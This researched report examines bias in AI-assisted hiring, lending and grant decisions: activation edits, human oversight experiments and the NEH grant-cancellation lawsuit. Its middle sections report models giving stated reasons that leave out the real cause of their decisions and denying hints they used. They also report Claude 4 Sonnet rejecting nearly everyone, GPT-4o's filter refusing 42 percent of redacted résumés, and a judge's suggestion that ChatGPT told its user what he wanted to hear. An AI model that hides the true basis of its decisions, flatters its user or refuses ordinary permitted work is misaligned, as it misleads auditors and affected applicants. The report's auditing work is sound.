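The gaps returned even with the anti-bias instructions still in place. With Meta's company description, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Gaps reached 12 points in the main results, which average over the four instructions, and 15 points for one combination of model, context and instruction. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

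The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted passages from the text of Meta's careers page that praised varied backgrounds and might have explained the direction of the gaps. Asking the three commercial models for a short explanation before the answer removed the racial gap. The gap came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10 percent, although that test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.

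Part of the increase may come from stricter selection. In the simple setting, the open models accepted 86 to 95 percent of candidates, which leaves little room for a gap. In the realistic setting they accepted 40 to 83 percent. Simple prompts may also be easier to recognise as fairness tests. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but under either one, an instruction that passes a simple test may fail when an employer uses it.

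Later work supports the doubts about whether instructions reduce bias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference overall, and the gap in favor of female names grew slightly for Llama 3.3.

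Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the gap and is a simpler remedy than editing a model. But the redacted résumés unexpectedly triggered GPT-4o's content filter, and the model refused 42 percent of the requests.

### What the internal edit achieved and what it cost

After Karvonen and Marks applied their edit to the four open models, the remaining gaps in realistic settings were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The table shows scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the share of candidates each model accepted, before and after the edit.

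| Model | MMLU score | Accepted, simple prompt | Accepted, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The loss of general ability was small except in Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance under realistic prompts mainly to correcting bias. That cannot fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate. If one group had been 12 points behind the other, closing the gap by raising the lower group would have increased the average by only 6 points. The edit evidently made this model more lenient in general, and the study did not measure whether it still picked the best candidates.

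The edit also worked when the résumés had no names. The researchers instead listed membership in an alumni network of either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black institutions, and the edit removed most of that gap even though its race direction came from unrelated scenarios. This suggests that the models inferred race from the college and did not just judge its prestige.

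The gap shrank when the researchers changed the representation, which is evidence that the representation helped cause the gap in these four models. Race may also have affected decisions in other ways, since a small gap sometimes remained, and another prompt could introduce proxies for race that the direction doesn't capture. The researchers couldn't edit GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini because their weights are private, so the result is only weak evidence about how race affects decisions in products built on them.

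An earlier attempt generalised less well. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They searched for a set of directions that together encoded race, rather than one direction per layer. The best set for Gemma had 500 dimensions out of 2,048. Averaging across races within that set cut Gemma's bias by 37 to 57 percent, but the edit could fail when the prompt had a different format.

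Gemma 2B also differed from the larger models in the direction of its bias, favouring white and Asian applicants. Telling it not to discriminate increased its bias score in hiring by 137 percent, and stronger wording made it reject everyone. Nguyen and Tan also tracked acceptance rates because a model that rejects everyone has no gap between groups.

No 2026 study appears to have repeated the edit by Karvonen and Marks on other models. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) suggests a useful control, which is to compare directions meant to represent a bias with random directions of the same length. Adding the age direction reduced stereotyped answers by 3 percentage points, while random directions had almost no effect. The religion direction did no better than random ones, so without the comparison the paper would have reported an effect that wasn't there.

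### Equal decisions with unequal activations

A model can represent a difference between groups without that difference affecting its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3 percent of applicants with white-associated names and 27.1 percent of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed in 22 pairs, of which 12 favored the applicant with the white-associated name and 10 favored the applicant with the Black-associated name.

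Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through nearly all the layers. When the researchers multiplied this difference by 40 and added it in the middle layers, the model turned down almost all of the 32 previously approved applicants with white-associated names in a test sample. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction for applicants with Black-associated names had little effect. In Qwen2.5, decisions for applicants with Black-associated names changed most easily, and in Llama 3.1 the method did not work reliably.

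Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that audits of outputs are insufficient. Their results show that the model's internal difference between names from different racial groups can change a decision when amplified, but at its natural strength it had almost no effect on approvals. Amplifying the differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect. However, those differences were smaller to begin with, so multiplying them by the same number produced a smaller change inside the model. Random directions of equal length would have been a fairer comparison.

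Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction representing expertise by comparing activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for sentences by beginners. Pushing Llama-3-8B away from expertise cut its hiring rate from 95 to 41 percent, so the direction can affect decisions. But the candidates this model rejected often scored higher for expertise than those it accepted, so the score is a doubtful measure of what normally drives its choices.

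Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender in that study. Fuentes and Mueller argue that the activations still contain hidden bias, but their evidence is inconsistent. They report differences in expertise scores by race and gender in the text, while in a figure caption they describe such differences as not significant. The finding is better treated as a reason to run more tests than as proof of discrimination.

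Internal measurements can also help explain where a bias comes from. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, which tests the effect of post-training on hiring bias more directly than comparing release dates does. Post-training multiplied the advantage of female and Black candidates by roughly five and the penalty for disabled candidates by about 2.5. Across the 20 post-trained models in the study, women were selected 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others.

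Before post-training, the models barely responded to qualifications either. Afterward, they weighted qualifications about 3.4 to 4.5 times as heavily, so much of the change came from the models learning to do the task at all. The advantages for female and Black candidates grew by a somewhat larger factor, while the disability penalty grew by a smaller one.

In the final layer of one model, Olmo-3-32B, post-training shifted the effects of race and gender towards hiring and the effect of disability slightly away from it. Averaged over all layers, the effect of disability also shifted slightly towards hiring, but less than the other two. Olmo-3's safety training data contained fewer passages supporting equality for disabled people than for women or racial minorities. This is a plausible cause of the smaller shift for disability, but nobody has tested it by changing the data.

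### Reasons that leave out the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. An auditor could read this text for signs of bias without access to the weights, and it might also serve as an explanation for a rejected applicant who has a legal right to one. But the text may leave out the real reason for the decision.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added text to prompts that hinted at a particular answer. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them. Later studies found reasoning models that denied seeing a hint they had evidently used.

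Karvonen and Marks identified 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its hiring decision when the name and pronouns changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker, whose résumé was otherwise identical. Its stated reason for accepting Williams was that her military experience was transferable, while one of its stated reasons for rejecting Baker was that a military background might not suit a technology company.

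Asking a model for reasons doesn't reliably prevent bias either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compared prompts with and without a required explanation across 18 models and found no dependable reduction in bias.

### Searching for factors that nobody thought to test

Most audits start with a short list of factors to test, such as race and gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for other factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasons.

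The researchers sorted the files for a task into ten groups of similar texts and showed three from each group to a language model, which proposed factors that might affect the decision. Another model then wrote two versions of each file, one that strengthened the factor and one that weakened or removed it. The model under test explained its reasoning and gave a decision for each version.

The researchers then dropped any factor that more than 30 percent of the explanations in split pairs cited as a justification, so an "unmentioned" factor could still be cited in up to 30 percent of them. For each remaining factor, they used McNemar's test to check whether the split pairs favoured one version, and corrected for the number of factors tested.

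They tested seven models on 1,336 hiring files, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table shows the main factors that raised acceptance rates.

| Task | Factor that helped the applicant | Models affected, out of 7 | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female name or pronouns | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black identity, usually signalled by a name | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
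| Hiring | Spanish language skills | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female gender | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | English proficiency | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| University | Female gender | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| University | Minority ethnicity | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

The hiring results show bias in the same direction as Karvonen and Marks found on the same résumés, but with smaller gaps. The loan results go in the opposite direction from the earlier mortgage experiment, in which GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants less often, so the direction of bias in lending also depends on the model and the test. An auditor would probably not have included language skills and formal writing among the attributes to test. Relying on them is not automatically unfair, since some may be relevant to the task.

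Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 when the loan application described him as Caucasian, treating the income as possible fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model treated the income as strong and approved the loan. This single pair proves little, because the settings allowed some randomness and the model might have decided differently on an identical application. The average gap of 6 points over 1,490 pairs is stronger evidence.

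Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by instructing a model to favour certain applicants, sometimes telling it to hide the preference and sometimes to state it. The method found 85 percent of the hidden preferences and correctly excluded all of the stated ones. Weaker preferences that arise in training may be harder to detect than these, which came from explicit instructions.

Only 35 of the 52 reported effects have a 95 percent interval that excludes zero. Those intervals don't account for the pairing of the files, which makes them wider than necessary, but the smallest effects still need to be replicated. The search also misses any factor that the proposing model doesn't suggest.

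A model that discusses race openly may not appear in these results. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned demographics, sometimes as an argument for admission and sometimes to dismiss them as irrelevant to a loan. The filter counted even a dismissal as a mention. An auditor therefore has to measure the effect of race on decisions whether or not the stated reasons refer to it.

### What access auditors need

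An auditor needs only black-box access to measure unequal decisions or run a search like the one by Arcuschin and colleagues. To explain why a particular product reaches those decisions, the auditor also needs its actual prompts, model version and cut-off scores. The auditor needs white-box access to test whether an internal representation causes a gap, or to check that an edit has removed it.

Developers have reasons to limit white-box access. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without permission and strip out its safeguards, and competitors could benefit from the developer's expensive work. Training records may also contain trade secrets or personal data. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors could carry out deeper audits with minimal security risks, and that reports should state what access the auditors had.

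Auditors don't necessarily need a copy of the weights, because a developer could run their code on its own computers and return the average activations and the decisions before and after an edit. The auditors would then need to confirm that the developer had tested the model that customers use, for example by comparing the tested model's answers with those of the public service.

A recruitment company that rents a closed model cannot inspect or edit its weights. It can remove names, change the prompt or switch models, and test how each change affects decisions, but only the developer could edit the model's internals.

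## Experiments on people who review a model's recommendations

An employer can also have a person review the model's recommendations and make the final decision. Several laws require this oversight, and many employers rely on it, assuming that the reviewer will notice and correct a biased recommendation. Researchers have tested this assumption on online volunteers, recruiters, doctors, admissions officers and social workers, with very different results.

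### Choosing interviewees with a biased assistant

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited US participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. Each participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with names and memberships that signalled their race. Other participants had rated these four work histories as similarly strong. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that selected that person, so every remaining decision selected two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

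Participants first chose without advice, then made three more choices with simulated AI recommendations that favoured neither group, one group moderately or one group completely. The researchers set the moderate level by measuring the bias of three real embedding models. They also tested the same bias in reverse. Half the jobs were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

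The table shows how often the recommendations favoured white candidates and how often participants gave white candidates two of the three places.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: participants | Poorly paid jobs: AI | Poorly paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
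| Moderately favour the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Completely favour white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Completely favour the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the model's bias was moderate, participants' choices stayed within about six percentage points of its recommendations. Participants favoured the preferred group significantly less often than the model did only when the bias was complete, and even then they gave that group two of the three interview places in 85 to 91 percent of decisions. These percentages overstate the effect on candidates, because the other group still got the third place. When participants favoured white candidates in 90.4 percent of decisions, white candidates received about 63 percent of the interviews.

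Because the candidates were equally strong, a participant with no preference lost nothing by accepting the tool's suggestion. A reviewer who sees a single list recommending two white men can't tell whether the tool is biased or those two are the best applicants. The bias becomes visible only over many decisions. The experiment is good evidence that individual reviewers pass on a bias they cannot see, but it does not show that they would reject a clearly better candidate on a tool's advice.

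Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing. This test, which employers sometimes use in bias training, measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status. Taking it first raised the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in well-paid jobs by about 13 points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices, so any benefit may come from being reminded of stereotypes.

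About half the participants rated the recommendations as good quality. Those who rated them poor still followed them in some conditions. When the tool completely favoured non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants' probability of choosing mostly white candidates fell by about 45 percentage points. People who called the recommendations unimportant shifted by only 4 points on average when a complete bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more when it is obvious. These results are exploratory, but they are a reason not to accept reviewers' own accounts of how much a tool influences them.

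### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them to. A recruiter makes an error of commission by interviewing an unsuitable applicant because of a high score, and an error of omission by overlooking a suitable applicant because of a low one.

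Medical experiments can test for errors of commission more directly, because the cases have known answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

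Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others.

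Warnings about specific cases seem to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors used advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other language models, so they would be less useful for catching mistakes or prejudices that the models share.

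Doctors in ordinary practice may behave differently. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from real consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely distinguish the two sets. This suggests the doctors were not copying the chatbot. But nobody had planted errors, so the trial is not evidence of whether the doctors would have caught any.

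### Professionals who override the system

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is reliable. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found a good deal of it among 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done sums or played a trust game for money, and the professionals earned more if they picked people who had done well.

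Some professionals decided without a model's recommendations. Others received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, and the researchers told its users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. But they were just as likely to follow the generic model, which discriminated, as the fair one, despite the warning. When they decided alone, they somewhat favoured women. The fair model's advice removed this preference, while the generic model's advice led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

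An override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. In this experiment, the professionals rejected about 45 percent of even the clearer recommendations, but the bias still affected their decisions because they did not selectively reject the biased ones. Overriding recommendations without regard to bias can reduce the bias but does not change its direction.

Reviewers may also accept advice mainly when it agrees with what they already think, which researchers call selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants did this, following the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own. Their results support the weaker claim that professionals' stated preferences affected whom they chose. The effect was about as large when professionals decided alone as when they had a model's advice.

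Overrides can reduce or increase disparities, so an auditor can't tell which happened from the override rate alone. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) cite examples of both in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. Staff who screened reports of child abuse reduced that gap to 9 percent. In Kentucky, judges widened the gap between Black and white defendants by overriding bail recommendations to impose harsher terms more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones.

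Lee and colleagues also ran a field experiment at a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications, and the researchers randomly chose which of two equally accurate models supplied it. The models gave different scores to more than 70 percent of applicants, but a higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, so the officers were not simply deferring to the score. But the experiment could not show whether they would correct a bias, because the two models used the same kinds of data and may have shared the same biases.

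*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Colorado covering 4,681 children. Child-protection teams were given a risk score for some families but not for others. The teams consulted the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available, but did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Even so, children whose teams had access to the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

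The tool also seems to have reduced racial bias in the reviewers' decisions. Among children with below-median risk scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children 60 percentage points more often than other children, while teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. The trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

### How far the online results apply to real reviewers

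The volunteers in the résumé experiment received $8.65 regardless of what they chose, and their decisions affected nobody's career. Most had little or no experience of hiring, but experience did not predict how they chose. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public changed their answers in response to advice more often than cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study did not test this.

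The radiologists and doctors show that professional status is not enough to prevent automation bias. The child-protection teams also had the advantage of discussing each family in groups of about five, and they had read the new allegation, which the model did not use. A recruiter who skims the same résumé that the model scored has no extra information to correct the model's score.

According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too much on automated advice, while having to answer to others makes them more careful. A recruiter with hundreds of files is under time pressure and may never have to explain a rejection. The results from admissions and child protection therefore show what careful review can achieve, but are weak evidence about routine screening. Both settings also used numerical scores from conventional prediction models.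 A language model can add a fluent explanation, which might make its advice more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

People examined the cases in all these experiments, but there was no meaningful review in the US grants case described in the next section.

### Applications that nobody opens

Reviewers can correct only the recommendations they look at. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites earlier research on exposure, the attention an applicant receives because of their place in a ranking. Applicants near the top get far more exposure, whether or not they get hired.

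Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 20 people in each group are suitable. A tool ranks all 200, and the recruiter opens only the top 20 profiles, which belong to nine suitable men, three suitable women and eight unsuitable people. Even if the recruiter judges all 20 correctly, only 45 percent of the suitable men and 15 percent of the suitable women advance.

This recruiter has overridden eight of 20 recommendations. That 40 percent rate can make the oversight look stronger than it is, because every override rejected an applicant the model had recommended. The recruiter cannot correct any ranking error among the other 180 applicants, who include 28 suitable people, 17 of them women.

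Recruiters who use a model's recommendations can reach more people if they also run their own searches. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 27 months of records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a model recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could review or skip this list, then run their own searches. They skipped it for 37 percent of the 58,765 vacancies. On average, they viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy, mostly as short summaries, and contacted 23 people.

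The table compares the rates at which women and men in the database were selected. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The model's top recommendations, without review | 0.70 |
| People recruiters contacted from the model's list | 0.79 |
| People recruiters found themselves after skipping the list | 0.81 |
| People recruiters found themselves after checking the list | 0.88 |
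| Everyone contacted for vacancies where recruiters checked the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters closed part of the gap by reviewing the model's list and more of it by searching beyond the list. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the model together produced fairer results than either alone. This conclusion is less certain than the improvement over the model's own list, because recruiters chose which lists to check, and the jobs for which they skipped the list may have been of a different kind. The ratios also cover everyone in the database, not just qualified people, so part of the gap may reflect the occupations that men and women work in. It is also unclear how the recruiters narrowed the gap, since the search results hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

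An employer without such a search tool can have recruiters open a random sample of low-ranked applications. In the invented example, a random 20 of the 180 unopened profiles would include about three suitable people on average. The recruiter could interview them, and the employer could use the result to estimate how many others the ranking had missed.

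## Evidence from court records

A lawsuit can show how an organisation used its own tool, because a court can order it to produce records that an outside auditor has no power to demand. In an experiment, by contrast, researchers choose the tool and the cases. In the United States, most of this court evidence comes from discovery, the stage before trial when each side has to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery can produce the prompt, the spreadsheet of answers, the emails about what to do with them, and testimony from the person responsible. It works as a kind of audit, although lawyers choose the questions and ask mainly what they need to win.

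Court documents differ in how strongly they support a factual claim. A complaint contains one side's allegations, which a judge assumes are true when deciding whether to dismiss the case early. In a statement of undisputed facts, one side lists facts and cites evidence for each, and the other side must admit or contest them. A judge who grants summary judgment decides a case without a trial, after concluding that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. Of the three cases below, only the first has led to detailed findings about how officials used a language model.

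### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds research, books, museums and archives. Expert panels, staff and an advisory council normally assess each application before the chairperson decides. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 recipients learned that the government was cancelling their grants, worth over $100 million in total. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations in roughly two decades at the agency. In those cases, the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

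Recipients could not tell from the termination letter how officials had chosen the grants. One version cited the agency's priorities, the President's agenda and an executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy, but did not mention diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or ChatGPT. The American Council of Learned Societies, two other scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees sued in May 2025.

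The government first produced 27 documents as the record of its decision. According to Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), they did not show who had selected the grants, by what criteria or from what information. In December 2025 she ordered the government to produce the rest. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, reports that the government handed over about 3,700 more documents in January but withheld 96 as privileged until she ordered their release. The additional documents and testimony contained the first evidence in the case of keyword searches and ChatGPT.

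Discovery also changed part of the result. In July 2025, McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations on free-speech grounds. But she found that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to prove that DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, had acted without legal authority. In May 2026, with the fuller record, she ruled for them on that claim too.

### How officials sorted the grants

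After President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for DEI, "environmental justice" and "gender ideology", NEH staff rated grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the sorting. Both were in their twenties, and neither had experience reviewing humanities projects.

Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for a list of terms he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "equality". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The list had no comparable terms for majority groups, such as "white" or "heterosexual", according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), which presents the plaintiffs' side.

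Fox then used ChatGPT on the grants that staff had rated not applicable. He submitted each grant's short description from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, give a brief explanation and stay under 120 characters. The government admitted that Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

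The words "at all" set a low bar, since many humanities projects have some connection with culture or identity. The way Fox combined the two rounds lowered it further. According to the plaintiffs, he marked every grant that the staff had flagged as DEI, and added every grant for which ChatGPT answered yes. A second screener used in this way can add grants to the list but can never remove one. If staff wrongly flagged 5 percent of unrelated grants, and ChatGPT wrongly flagged 30 percent of the rest, the combined list would include 33.5 percent of all unrelated grants. (These percentages are invented, because nobody has established the true error rates.)

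News of the case can easily run several different counts together.

| Number of grants | What the number covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1,162 | Grants that staff rated not applicable and Fox submitted to ChatGPT | Plaintiffs' statement |
| 1,057 | Grants marked as DEI by either the staff or ChatGPT | Plaintiffs' statement; McMahon uses the same total |
| About 400 | Grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had marked as DEI | Plaintiffs' statement |
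| More than 1,400 | Grants that DOGE terminated | McMahon's opinion |
| About 40 | Grants from the Biden years that DOGE spared | McMahon's opinion |

The figure of 1,057 is therefore not the number of times ChatGPT answered yes. If the 400 unmarked grants are the ones for which it answered no, it answered yes for roughly 760 of the 1,162 grants that NEH staff had considered unrelated to DEI, or about two-thirds.

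### What ChatGPT labelled as DEI

Some of the labels make little sense under any common definition of DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building and waste codes. Its explanation restated the project and ended with "#DEI". The answer was about 180 characters long, well over Fox's limit, and used the phrase "this description", which the plaintiffs say the prompt prohibited. Anyone checking a sample of the answers could have noticed that the model was not following its instructions.

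Other labels reflected a more consistent idea of DEI. One grant would have funded a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, the period after the US Civil War. ChatGPT labeled the grant as DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. When a lawyer asked Fox whether he agreed, he said he did because the film focused on "a singular race".

The court had to decide why the government cancelled the grant, and ChatGPT's sentence about civil rights was relevant to that question because Fox had adopted the explanation as his own. The sentence does not prove how ChatGPT produced the label, since a model's explanation can leave out the real cause of its output.

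Two grants for projects about veterans are nearly a matched pair. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because the project recognised their contributions. It answered no for a project in which veterans, serving soldiers and other people in West Texas would read literature about war, because that project "focuses on veterans". McMahon concluded that the difference was the veterans' ethnicity.

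The explanations support her conclusion, but the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because the projects also differed in other ways. One honoured military service, while the other was a reading programme. An auditor could resubmit the first description without "Chinese American" and run both versions several times to see how much the answers vary by chance.

The American Council of Learned Societies also asserts that ChatGPT never labelled a grant as DEI because it involved a white, male or other majority group. One of McMahon's examples complicates this claim, because ChatGPT linked the restoration of a colonial house in Albany, New York, to DEI on the grounds that the work would celebrate Dutch colonial culture. A proper test would compare the share of descriptions mentioning each group that ChatGPT labelled as DEI. Outsiders may be able to attempt this, because the court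 made the spreadsheet of DOGE's review public in March 2026, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026). A later ruling allowed the scholarly groups to repost videos of the testimony, according to Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to please him. This is possible, but she cites no test of it. The answer about the West Texas project shows that ChatGPT did not always say yes. An auditor could test the suggestion by asking a neutral question, such as which of several subjects a project concerns, and comparing the resulting labels with the original ones.

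### A reviewer without authority

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the spreadsheets used to choose grants for termination. He described its answers as an "intermediary step", which implies that a person made the real decision, but neither he nor the government identified any grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

On April 1, 2025, Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, emailed Fox to say that funding should continue wherever the explanation showed no connection with DEI, but acknowledged that it was "your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation, and Fox sent out most of the termination letters the next day with McDonald's name at the bottom. Nobody had told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations, and he later testified that several of them did not justify cancelling the grant.

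The experiments on human oversight tested whether reviewers notice bad recommendations. McDonald noticed some but could not stop them. An auditor would have been reassured to hear that a senior official had seen the list before the letters went out, but would have learned more by asking whether that official could remove a grant from it, and how often this had happened.

The labels explain less of the outcome than their prominence in the case suggests. According to the plaintiffs, DOGE also reviewed the roughly 400 grants without a DEI label and presumed them wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. Even if all 40 surviving grants came from this group, about 90 percent of the unlabelled grants were cancelled. A "no" from ChatGPT therefore gave a grant only a small chance of survival. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of those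 to keep, so a "yes" removed even that chance.

McMahon also compared the grants that survived with those that were cancelled. The list of grants to keep included projects on Victorian poets, a German philosopher and an Italian composer, but apparently none about Indigenous Americans. This fits her finding that officials used protected characteristics to choose grants. The comparison is limited as statistical evidence because the list was short and consisted largely of archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington. A fuller comparison would also need the number of grants on each subject before the cancellations.

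### "The Government's chosen instrument"

The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own under the Constitution. She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for invented cases in a brief.

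McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by penalising projects for a perceived viewpoint and for their association with the Biden administration. McMahon also held that they violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make the decisions.

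The equal-protection ruling concerns disparate treatment. The plaintiffs did not need to calculate a callback gap or an impact ratio, because the search terms, the explanations and Fox's testimony were direct evidence of the criteria. In an ordinary hiring case, where the prompt might mention only skills and experience, plaintiffs would probably need statistics.

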